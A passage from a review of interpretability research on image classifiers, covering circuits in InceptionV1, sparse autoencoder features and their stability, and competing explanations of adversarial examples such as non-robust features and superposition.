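Their best-known example is a car detector in one of InceptionV1's middle layers. The neurons that excite it include a window detector and a wheel detector in the previous layer. The weights from the window detector are most positive at the top of the filter, and the weights from the wheel detector are most positive at the bottom. So the neuron responds to an upright car, with its windows above its wheels.

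Some invented weights show why the positions matter:

| Earlier feature | Weight at top | Weight at bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | +2 | −1 |
| Wheels | −1 | +2 |

Suppose the bias is −3 and each feature has an activation of 1 where it occurs. An upright car gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 − 3 = −5, which the network replaces with zero. Windows at the top without wheels give 2 − 3 = −1, which also becomes zero. The neuron activates only when both parts are in the right places, which neither a list of important neurons nor a heat map would show.

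These grids are slightly simplified. Many InceptionV1 layers compress the channels before applying the larger filter. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together, which leaves out the step between them that sets negative values to zero.

In the next layer, the network spreads the car detector's signal over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. This is an example of superposition, which Olah and colleagues think saves neurons for more important tasks. A later layer can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. This is an argument against treating neurons as the basic unit, because the car feature in the layer with the dog neurons corresponds to a direction and not to any single neuron.

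Researchers can also use a circuit to predict what will happen if they edit it. InceptionV1 has separate neurons for animal heads that face left and heads that face right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This is a good test because researchers can use the circuit to predict which photographs the network will misclassify, which they couldn't do with an explanation that mentioned only "dog heads". The slides don't give error rates or the classes the network chose instead.

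### Searching for circuits automatically

Finding circuits by hand takes a lot of time. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) start from a few example images of a visual concept and trace how the activations of neurons in successive layers depend on one another.

Their measure, cross-layer attribution, combines a neuron's activation with the gradient of a neuron in the next layer with respect to it. The activation shows whether the earlier neuron is relevant to the example images, and the gradient shows how much the later neuron would respond to a change in it. The strongest connections form the circuit. The measure resembles the estimate in the activation atlas, except that the target is another neuron instead of a logit.

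The poster for *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* describes two ways to edit the circuit that the method finds. "Circuit pruning" removes every neuron in the circuit. "Edge pruning" corrupts only the connections between the circuit's first and second layers, so it can preserve a neuron's other uses. This is useful for a neuron such as a curve detector, which helps the network detect both wheels and the rims of pans.

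Rajaram and colleagues report that the circuits they found causally affect the network's output. They also pruned circuits to protect CLIP, a model that matches images with text, against textual attacks, in which written words mislead the model about an image. Removing a circuit for text should have this effect, so the result supports their account of what the circuit does. But a circuit for a concept does not by itself explain why the network chooses one class over another. A search for "wheel" would find much the same neurons whether the network was choosing between a convertible and a sports car or between a car and a boat.

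*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* looks for the circuit behind each class's output unit by removing connections. It scores the remaining circuit by how well it can take over the output unit's function. The median circuit needed 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score. With a median of 13.3% of the connections left, the score peaked at 188% of the original. The paper proposes that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes some of this competition.

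If that is right, a circuit extracted for one class may leave out the connections the network uses to tell that class from a rival. The overlap between class circuits ranged from under 1% to over 99%. If two classes share nearly all their connections, a diagram of either circuit would mostly show what they have in common, like the metal pan in the fictional network.

A search could instead target the comparison between two classes. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) finds class circuits in vision transformers by patching in activations from a corrupted copy of each image. The copy lacks the evidence for the object but otherwise remains fairly natural. The method keeps the connections that matter for the decision and checks them by steering the model. Using a photograph of the rival class in place of the corrupted copy would make this a search for connections that separate the two classes, though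 results from transformers may not carry over to convolutional networks.

Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) give much weaker evidence in *EXP-CAM*. They mask most of a photograph, pick the most active channels for the rest, and score the link from each final feature $j$ to class $y$ as $|W_{y,j}|\,|h_j|$. The absolute values discard the sign, so a feature that counts heavily against the class can rank as high as one that supports it. They add gradients to the circuit diagram, but show the circuit for only one photograph and don't test the effect of removing it.

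### Finding directions with a sparse autoencoder

If a layer spreads a feature over several neurons, researchers need a way to find its direction. The kind of sparse autoencoder that CODEC applies to contributions also works on activations, where each item in its dictionary is a direction. For an activation vector $x$ from one position in an image, the encoder computes a list of feature activations

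$$z = \max(0,\ W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

and the decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(\hat{x},x) + \lambda\,\text{mean}(|z|).$$

The first term is the mean squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises total feature activation, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the description sparser.

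Suppose a layer has two channels with activations of 4 and 3, and a dictionary contains three directions: $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$. Four times the first plus three times the second rebuilds the vector exactly, with a total activation of 7. Five times the third also rebuilds it exactly, with a total of 5. The penalty is therefore lower for one combined feature than for two separate channels.

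This comparison is fair because all three directions have length 1. If their lengths could vary, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making its directions longer and its feature activations smaller. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each feature's activation by the length of its direction.

### Curve detectors that no neuron showed

Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, with dictionaries two to eight times the layer's size. She sampled ten positions from each ImageNet training image, favouring positions with large activations, because most of an image's background produces small ones.

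The known curve detectors left gaps at some orientations, where no single neuron responded to a curve. When Gorton tested the dictionary's features on drawn curves, some closely matched the known detectors and others filled several of the gaps. So the layer represents those orientations, but a search through its individual neurons would miss them.

The autoencoders also split up neurons that had seemed to have mixed meanings. The activity of one neuron, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a feature for boundaries in general and another for fur boundaries in the same orientation. Another neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. Its three main features were a detector for each curve and, less helpfully, one that still responded to both.

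Gorton suspected that the remaining double detector was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the double feature's maximum activation fell and the maximum activations of the two single-curve features rose. This supports her suspicion, but it also shows that the features depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

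Gorton describes the study as a very early report and gives examples instead of a systematic count. The study is good evidence that InceptionV1 represents more curves than can be found by looking at individual neurons. It provides no evidence about whether those curves help the network tell classes apart, because she did not change any feature to see what happened to the predicted class.

### A test on similar aircraft

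In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) made such changes using classes that look alike. Sharma retrained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network, to sort aircraft photographs into 70 families, such as Boeing 737 and Boeing 747. It reached 92.2% accuracy on test images.

The last convolutional stage has 768 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, so each photograph provides 49 activation vectors. Sharma's dictionary had 8,192 features and accounted for 99.78% of the variance in the test activations. Sharma looked at the 50 image patches that activated each feature most and chose eight features to test, with labels such as "rear landing gear", "flap track fairings" (the pods under a wing) and "struts between a biplane's wings". None responded only to the part in its label. The landing-gear feature, for example, also responded to some engines.

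The tests used each feature's 50 top patches. In one set, Sharma blurred the patch in the photograph, or a 3 × 3 block of patches around it, and compared the effect with blurring a random area. In the other, Sharma left the photograph alone and set the feature to zero in the autoencoder's description, either at the patch's position or everywhere, before passing the rebuilt activations on to the classifier. The control for this was a random feature. The margin in the table is the correct class's logit minus the highest rival logit, averaged over the eight features:

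| Change | Fall in margin | Fall in margin, control | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.623 | 0.110 | 1.5% |
| Blur 3 × 3 patches | 4.909 | 1.106 | 22.0% |
| Remove feature at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Remove feature everywhere | 0.113 | 0.001 | 0% |

The features clearly occur in parts of the image that matter to the prediction. But removing a feature had only a small fraction of the effect of blurring the larger area where it occurred, and never changed the prediction. Sharma measured these effects relative to an unedited reconstruction, so the autoencoder's reconstruction errors don't explain the difference.

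Sharma's explanation is that the classifier relies on many features and positions together. A 3 × 3 blur covers up to nine of the 49 grid positions and affects everything there, while the other edit removes one of 8,192 features. The dictionary may also have divided one aircraft part among several features, so that removing one left the others in place. Removing related features as a group, which Sharma suggests for future work, would help settle this.

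The random-feature control is probably too easy to beat. In a sparse description most features are already at zero, so removing one at random will usually do nothing. A fairer control would remove another feature that was active in the same photograph.

The results for individual features are more interesting for a comparison between classes. These are the effects of removing a feature everywhere:

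| Feature | Fall in correct class's logit | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Wing and engine areas, Boeing 747 | 0.237 | 0.352 |
| Rear landing gear, Boeing 737 | 0.073 | 0.114 |
| Cabin windows on airliners | 0.074 | 0.016 |

The landing gear and the cabin windows contributed almost equally to the correct class. But when Sharma removed the windows, the highest rival logit also fell by 0.058, so the margin hardly changed. When Sharma removed the landing gear, the highest rival logit rose by 0.041. This would make sense if many airliners have similar windows while the landing-gear feature is particular to the 737. The effects are small, and the highest rival can differ between photographs, so the study doesn't show what separates any particular pair of aircraft.

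### Would another training run find the same features?

The neurons of a trained network are fixed, but training an autoencoder from different random numbers can produce a different dictionary. This matters because different dictionaries can lead to different explanations, as the two-channel example shows. Suppose the first channel adds its activation of 4 to a logit difference and the second subtracts its activation of 3, for a net contribution of 1. A dictionary of separate channels has two strong, opposing features, while one with the combined direction has a single weak feature that contributes 5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 1. Both descriptions are exact, but removing the top feature lowers the difference by 4 with the first dictionary and by 1 with the second.

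*Archetypal SAE* (2025) measures how far two dictionaries agree by pairing up their directions as well as possible and averaging the cosine of the angle within each pair:

$$\text{Stability}(D,D') = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(d_i,\ d'_{\pi(i)}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is a way of pairing the $n$ directions of one dictionary with those of the other. The value is 1 for identical dictionaries. For a common type of sparse autoencoder trained on DINOv2, a vision transformer, it was about 0.5 across four runs that differed only in their random seed.

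As a first approximation, the paper takes this to mean that half the concepts survived and the other half are new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every direction had a partner 60 degrees away, and then none would have survived exactly. *Archetypal SAE* proposes a constraint on the dictionary and reports much better stability with no loss in reconstruction quality.

*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes the reason for that improvement. The constrained runs all started from the same decoder, so they could have ended with similar directions because they never moved far, even if training did nothing to bring them together. The paper also criticises how the dictionaries were processed for the comparison, but its main objection doesn't depend on this. It recommends starting from different dictionaries and plotting the distance between them throughout training. That seems the right test, because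 agreement between runs is evidence of a real feature only if they could have disagreed.

A feature's contribution depends on both its direction and its activation, so a stable dictionary of directions doesn't guarantee stable contributions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in some settings the directions are fairly stable between training runs while the activations are not. The paper therefore calls an autoencoder identifiable only if independent training runs on unlimited data would give approximately the same directions and the same activations, apart from their order and sign.

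*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the encoder, which has to produce all the feature activations in a single step. In the two-channel example, an encoder that only measured how well the vector $(4,3)$ matched each direction would give activations of 4, 3 and 5, although the third direction alone can describe the vector. Choi and colleagues instead solve a small optimisation problem for each vector to find the best sparse description. Across four vision and language settings, their dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent, and their feature activations 35.9% more consistent, than the average of six kinds of sparse autoencoder.

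So the instability comes at least partly from the method, and researchers can reduce it. There is less evidence about dictionary size. A larger dictionary might divide "landing gear" into nose gear and rear gear, and removing either one would then have a smaller effect. Sharma trained only one dictionary and warns that a larger one might give different results. Until someone repeats the aircraft tests with other seeds and sizes, the small effects could be due to the dictionary as much as to the classifier.

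### Predicting the change in the logit difference

One way to choose between neurons, directions and circuits is to ask which of them best predicts what happens to the logit difference when a researcher changes something. At the last layer of a network like ResNet-50, the weights give the answer for a neuron directly. They also give it for a dictionary feature with direction $d_i$ and average activation $\bar{z}_i$. Removing it from the reconstruction lowers the difference between classes A and B by

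$$\bar{z}_i\,(w_A-w_B)\cdot d_i.$$

Both predictions follow from arithmetic, so they are correct even if nobody knows what the neuron or the direction represents. Predicting the change from the unit's supposed meaning, or from an edit several layers earlier, is a harder test.

Single neurons do reasonably well when each has one meaning. Bau and colleagues' channels for snow and mountains mattered for recognizing "ski resort", as their labels would suggest. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars will fail the test on some photographs, whatever label it is given.

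Directions have the best evidence for actual pairs of classes, mainly from Visser and colleagues' tests of the logit difference. But Herdt and Otero Baguer's low success rate on an ordinary ResNet-50 shows that not every direction that separates two classes works as an explanation.

Circuits can make the most detailed predictions, such as which way an animal has to face for an edit to cause a mistake. Of the three, only circuits show how the network computes a feature from simpler ones. But the published edits test whether a network recognises a concept or a class, and none comes with a prediction of the change in the logit difference between two named classes. Directions close to the output are therefore the better-supported explanation, for now, of why a network predicted one class rather than another, provided that the same directions appear in a second training run.

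## What do imperceptible perturbations reveal about the features in use?

Researchers must decide beforehand what to change when they remove a feature, blur part of an aircraft or paste in a baseball. In an adversarial attack, an algorithm instead searches for a change to the pixels, too small to see, that switches the network's classification from "wok" to "frying pan". This change must affect something the classification depends on, so it ought to reveal what separates the two classes. But it usually looks like noise, and researchers still disagree about what the noise consists of.

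### Computing the perturbation

To move an image $x$ from class A to class B, the algorithm looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \big[z_B(x+\delta) - z_A(x+\delta)\big],$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. Researchers usually measure the size either as the length of $\delta$ or as the largest change to any single pixel value.

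The problem has an exact solution if the logits depend linearly on whatever the algorithm can change. Suppose it could change the activations just before the last layer. The logit difference would then change by $(w_B - w_A)\cdot\delta$. For a given length, this is greatest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $w_B - w_A$:

$$\delta^* = \epsilon\,\frac{w_B - w_A}{\lVert w_B - w_A\rVert}.$$

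In the fictional network, an attack towards "frying pan" would change the activations in proportion to −0.6 for the noodles, 0 for the metal pan and 0.7 for the long handle. The smallest change that removes the wok's lead of 0.5 lowers the noodle activation from 2 to about 1.65, raises the handle activation from 1 to about 1.41 and leaves the metal pan activation at 3.

Stevinson and colleagues prove the same result for the input of a network with two linear layers. The best perturbation is proportional to $W_e^\top(w_B - w_A)$, where $W_e$ is the matrix that maps the input to the activations. They add that with more than two classes, the perturbation may also have to overcome a third class that lies between A and B.

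A real network is not linear, so an algorithm called projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the pixels step by step, as in feature visualisation, but pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds the size limit. PGD usually follows the gradient of a training loss for class B, which is much the same as the gradient of the logit difference when A and B share nearly all the probability.

Each change can be tiny because there are so many of them. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose, as an invented example, that increasing any one of these numbers shifts the logit difference by 0.001 per unit, upwards for some numbers and downwards for others. Changing every number by 0.008 in whichever direction raises the logit difference adds 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.008, or about 1.2. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel, shifting the total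 by only around 0.003.

### Patterns that predict the class but break easily

The noise may work by changing patterns that people can't see but that do predict the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call these patterns non-robust features and argue that much of the vulnerability comes from them. Alternatively, the noise might exploit a fault in the network, such as a large weight on a pattern that is useless on new photographs.

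Their definitions use two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation allowed for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

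Non-robust features are useful because they correlate with the correct class, but an imperceptible perturbation can reverse that correlation. Suppose a faint texture has a correlation of 0.5 with "wok", and a perturbation can lower it by as much as 0.8, to −0.3. The texture then points to the wrong class. The curve of the rim has a correlation of only 0.4, but the same perturbation can lower it by at most 0.1, to 0.3. Ordinary training optimizes for correct answers on unmodified photographs, so it does not favor the rim for being more robust.

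Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple case that shows why the best classifier can be fragile. The data form two Gaussian clouds with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier computes the score $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ and chooses a class by its sign. If the inputs are independent, the weight of each input is its mean divided by its variance.

An invented example has a classifier that tells woks from frying pans using two inputs. The visible input averages 1 for woks and −1 for frying pans, with a standard deviation of 1. The faint input averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both are equally informative, since each mean is one standard deviation from zero. But each input's weight is its mean for woks divided by its variance, which gives 1/1 = 1 for the visible input and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for the faint one. A typical wok therefore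 scores 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. Lowering the faint input by 0.2 brings this score to zero, while the visible input would have to fall by 2 to do the same. Changing the weights to reduce this sensitivity would make the classifier less accurate on ordinary data.

Adversarial training, the usual defence, perturbs the training images as the network learns and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. In the two-cloud case, it replaces $\Sigma$ with

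$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ depends on the size of the perturbations. With $\lambda = 10$, the weight of the visible input falls from 1 to 0.84 and that of the faint one from 10 to 0.73. In effect, the classifier treats the faint input as much noisier than it is.

### Learning from mislabelled images

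Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on real photographs by building new training sets. For one set, they wanted to keep only the features that a robust network uses. They started with a network that had undergone adversarial training and took its activations $g(x)$ just before the last layer. To make a new version $x_r$ of a training image, perhaps a ship, they started from an unrelated image, perhaps a frog, and changed its pixels to minimise

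$$\lVert g(x_r) - g(x)\rVert_2.$$

The researchers labeled the resulting image "ship". They had chosen the starting image, a frog, without regard to the label, so anything left over from it was useless for predicting "ship". They then trained a new network on images made this way, without attacks during training. It did well on the original test images and resisted perturbations. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one, the new images tended to look more like the starting images. A network trained on them still did well on the test images but had almost no resistance to perturbations.

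So the training data can determine whether ordinary training produces a fragile network. That experiment reveals less about what the non-robust features are, so Ilyas and colleagues used another to study them. They took a photograph of a cat, for example, perturbed it imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a dog, and labelled it "dog". They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on unmodified photographs with correct labels.

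They chose the new labels in two ways. In one version, each image got a random class. In the other, a fixed rule determined the new class, so that every cat became a dog, for example. They used CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
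| Perturbed images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. To a person, all the training images in the last two rows seem mislabeled, except the few whose random class was the original one. The networks must therefore have learned from the perturbations.

The 43.7% figure is stronger evidence than the 63.3% figure, although it is lower. Visible features are uninformative when the labels are random, but they are misleading under the fixed rule, where a network that learned only from them would classify every real cat as a dog and score close to zero. This network apparently learned enough from the perturbations to overcome that.

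The experiments also suggest why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images perturbed against a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from those images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. This result is consistent with different networks learning similar non-robust features from the same data.

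"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes that as long as networks rely on features people can't perceive, an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. If this is right, people will never be able to name some of the evidence that favours "wok" over "frying pan". That would limit most of the methods described so far, since nearly all of them end with someone recognising what a picture shows.

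### Some perturbations are just faults

Several researchers offered other explanations in a published discussion of the paper. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, argued that the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. Ilyas's team illustrate this in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation that can shift it by 0.1. When the images are given random new labels, the feature is at first unrelated to the label. The attack then shifts it by 0.1 towards the new label, creating a small correlation that a network could learn from. Goh estimated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label version.

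Leakage can't explain the fixed-rule result. If the rule relabels every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat, the feature's correlation with the new label starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9, so a network that learned from this feature would still associate it with the wrong class.

Goh also found a gap in the definitions. A useful, non-robust feature could be a useful, robust feature combined with a useless, fragile one. An attack would flip the fragile part, even if no invisible pattern predicted the class. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definitions allow this, but their results don't fit it. With such a feature, the attack in the fixed-rule version would have changed only the useless part, so the new network would have linked the robust part with the wrong class and failed on real photographs.

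Eric Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* proposed that the new network was merely copying the old one. Wallace showed that networks can learn from many kinds of wrong labels. For example, a moderately accurate network might label a horse on grass as "frog" because it links green backgrounds with frogs. A second network trained on such labels learns the same link and gets some real frogs right. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this restates their own hypothesis. The second network can copy the first one's features, but those features help it classify real photographs only if they were already predictive. This seems right to me, though it means the experiment shows which patterns a trained network has found useful and can't show that the patterns exist independently of such networks.

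The most important objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He found a way to make adversarial examples that fool the network under attack but don't transfer to others. New networks trained on these examples did not learn to classify real photographs. He also made an artificial dataset on which ordinary networks became vulnerable only if some labels were wrong or the network overfitted, so this kind of vulnerability is a fault in the network.

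Engstrom and colleagues answer that they never meant to rule out faults. They claim that repairing the faults would not remove all adversarial examples, because some come from features that work. They also point out that Nakkiran's result fits their own, because the examples that don't transfer are the ones a new network can't learn from.

This settles much of the original dispute, but it makes individual perturbations harder to interpret. If a perturbation makes a network label a wok as a frying pan by exploiting a fault, it shows a weakness in that network but very little about how the network classifies ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) draws the same distinction and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data. A sensible first check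 is to try the perturbation on an independently trained network.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter standard. If non-robust features were as useful as those in natural images, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, not just the labels of one task. As its title suggests, the paper casts doubt on whether they meet this standard. If they don't, that is a reason not to treat them as properties of woks or frying pans. It matters less to the question of which features a classifier uses, because a classifier can rely on a pattern that is useful only for telling its own classes apart.

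### Patterns entangled with visible ones

The argument so far treats robust and non-robust features as separate, like the visible and faint inputs in the two-cloud example. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions this, proposing that non-robust features typically respond to small patterns that mean nothing to a person by themselves but occur together with larger, recognisable ones. A few pixels of fine edge along a noodle would be an example. An attack can alter those pixels without disturbing the noodle as a whole, so the perturbation looks meaningless even though the feature is related to noodles.

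According to the paper, other non-robust features may respond to artefacts of the dataset, which are predictive but have no connection with anything robust. An example might be a faint pattern left by the camera that took most of the wok pictures. An explanation that labels the evidence "noodles" is rough but fair when the non-robust feature is connected with a robust one, and wrong when it responds to an artefact.

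The evidence for entanglement comes from *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, which reports that adversarial examples computed on robust classifiers transfer better to other networks than those computed on ordinary classifiers, whether or not the attack aims at a particular class. This is good evidence that the two kinds of network share features, since an attack computed on a robust network should have little effect on an ordinary one if they used quite different patterns. To fool a robust network, an attack presumably has to change the larger pattern, which also changes the smaller patterns that ordinary networks use. The evidence is indirect for any one feature, because an attack changes thousands of pixels and nobody has traced which small pattern goes with which large one.

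### How small overlaps add up

A third explanation places the problem inside the network. When features are in superposition, their directions overlap, so raising one slightly raises others. If the directions $v_i$ have length 1 and the activations are $a_i$, reading off feature $j$ gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. Suppose 100 features each overlap the "noodles" direction by 0.05, and a perturbation raises each of them by 0.1. Each adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the noodles reading, but together they add 0.5.

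In an ordinary photograph, few of the 100 features would be active. If four had an activation of 1, they would together add 0.2, which a network can learn to ignore by subtracting, say, 0.3 before its cut-off at zero. The attack raises the total to 0.7, so 0.4 remains after the subtraction, as if the picture contained a few noodles. With the fictional network's weights, that 0.4 would move the logit difference 0.24 towards "wok".

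The perturbation would be a mixture of 100 faint patterns for features that might respond to fur, brickwork or printed text, and nothing in it would look like noodles. These features would be connected to noodles only because this layer stores them in directions that overlap with the "noodles" direction. On this account, looking at the perturbation is a poor way to find out what the network uses to recognise a wok, even if the attack works entirely by raising the "noodles" feature. Measuring which internal features the perturbation changes would be more informative.

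Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that this mechanism could explain all the main facts about adversarial examples. The effect can build up from layer to layer, because false activations in one layer become the input to the next. To explain the experiment with wrong labels, they propose that attacks contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right, but none of their experiments tests this.

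### Controlling the overlap in toy models

Their experiments began with a network small enough for the overlap to be measured exactly. It compresses 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then tries to rebuild them:

$$h = Wx,\qquad x' = \max(0,\ W^\top h + b).$$

Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often the input features were zero. When features are rarely active, they seldom interfere, so the network can store more of them in the same space. The researchers trained 30 networks, ranging from one where every feature was always present to one where each was present 10% of the time. They then attacked the networks with perturbations 10% as long as an average input and measured how much worse the reconstruction became.

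Vulnerability increased with the number of features stored per dimension, except for a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Changing how often features occur also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the sparser networks look more robust.

They then tested the reverse by training the same kinds of network on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension for the same data. In one comparison, the average overlap between features in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one. Some networks were more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter as well as their number.

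Nobody knows the true features of a ResNet-18, so the researchers used an indirect measure for real images. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18s that others had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. If a layer contains fewer features or less interference, an autoencoder with a fixed number of active units should reconstruct its activations more accurately. Reconstruction error fell as the networks' robustness increased.

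Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of anything except reduced superposition that would have this effect. Another possible explanation is that robust networks discard a lot of fine detail, so their activations vary in fewer ways and would be easier to rebuild whether or not the remaining features overlap. They rescaled the activations to have similar statistics, but this wouldn't remove such a difference. They also changed the robustness of the ResNet-18s and observed a sign of superposition, but had no way to change superposition and see whether robustness changed. The claim that superposition affects robustness therefore rests on the toy models.

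They also counted how many autoencoder features were active in each image. In the last stage, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 for images attacked with PGD, but only to 128 for a simpler, single-step attack. The increase under PGD is consistent with an attack that raises many features slightly. But an autoencoder may also use more features to describe any activation unlike those in its training data, so a useful control would be an image with an equally unusual but harmless change.

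### Predicting the attack from the class vectors

Stevinson and colleagues predict more specifically that, if attacks exploit overlap, researchers should be able to calculate in advance which features an attack will change. They tested this on artificial data in which each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. With this data, they could determine whether a perturbation had fooled the network or had really changed the class, which is a matter of judgement for photographs.

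Their networks passed the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The average cosine similarity between the perturbations that PGD found and the ones their formula predicts was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

The high similarity mostly confirms that PGD works, because PGD follows the gradient, which in these linear networks has to be a combination of differences between class vectors. Changing the amount of superposition gives better evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class directions no longer overlapped and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With 2 dimensions, accuracy under attack was 98.7% for 2 classes, 75.8% for 4, 31.0% for 6 and 11.1% for 8.

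They also showed how overlap could explain transfer. When the inputs were independent of one another, networks with different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and an attack on one network fooled another only 5% of the time. When evidence for certain classes tended to appear together, the networks' arrangements were more similar. Transfer rose to 33% when the classes were linked in pairs and to 98% when all of them were linked.

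This weakens the earlier check of whether a perturbation also fools a second network. A perturbation that does may use a pattern that predicts the class, but it may also exploit an overlap that both networks have because they learned from the same data. Training a new network on the perturbed images, as Ilyas and colleagues did, is a stricter test, but it requires a whole training set of perturbations and reveals little about any single perturbation.

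Stevinson and colleagues then turned to images, inserting a narrow layer before the logits of their vision transformers. The class vectors predict what an attack should do to classes that are neither its source nor its target. If an attack moves the activations along $w_B - w_A$, the logit of another class $c$ should change in proportion to

$$w_c\cdot(w_B - w_A).$$

For example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered its output for "horse" and raised its output for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between the predicted and measured effects on the other classes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. When Stevinson and colleagues repeated this with ResNet-50, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33. The finding therefore holds for a convolutional network too, but mainly when a narrow layer forces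 the classes to overlap.

Another result in the paper suggests that overlap between class vectors doesn't determine how vulnerable an image classifier is. When Stevinson and colleagues widened the transformer's narrow layer from 2 dimensions to 10, the average overlap fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. They present this as evidence against the idea that narrow layers are vulnerable only because they have less capacity. It also seems to me to count against their own explanation, at least for the last layer, since removing most of the overlap there hardly helped. Overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible. They claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, and leave open whether other causes matter more in practice.

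### Robust networks with more features

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested networks of different sizes and found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. This suggests that superposition isn't the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, because if it were, adversarial training should always reduce it.

Their measure also starts with a sparse autoencoder. They calculate each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many images, and from these shares the number of "effective features":

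$$F = e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

Four features with equal shares of the activation give $F = 4$. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is only about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition, and a value above 1 means that the features have to share dimensions.

In small networks that sorted images of digits or clothing, adversarial training increased the number of effective features when there were two classes, at most doubling it. With ten classes, it reduced the number by as much as 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the deepest layers ended up with up to four times as many as before. When the network was a quarter as wide, the deep layers no longer gained features.

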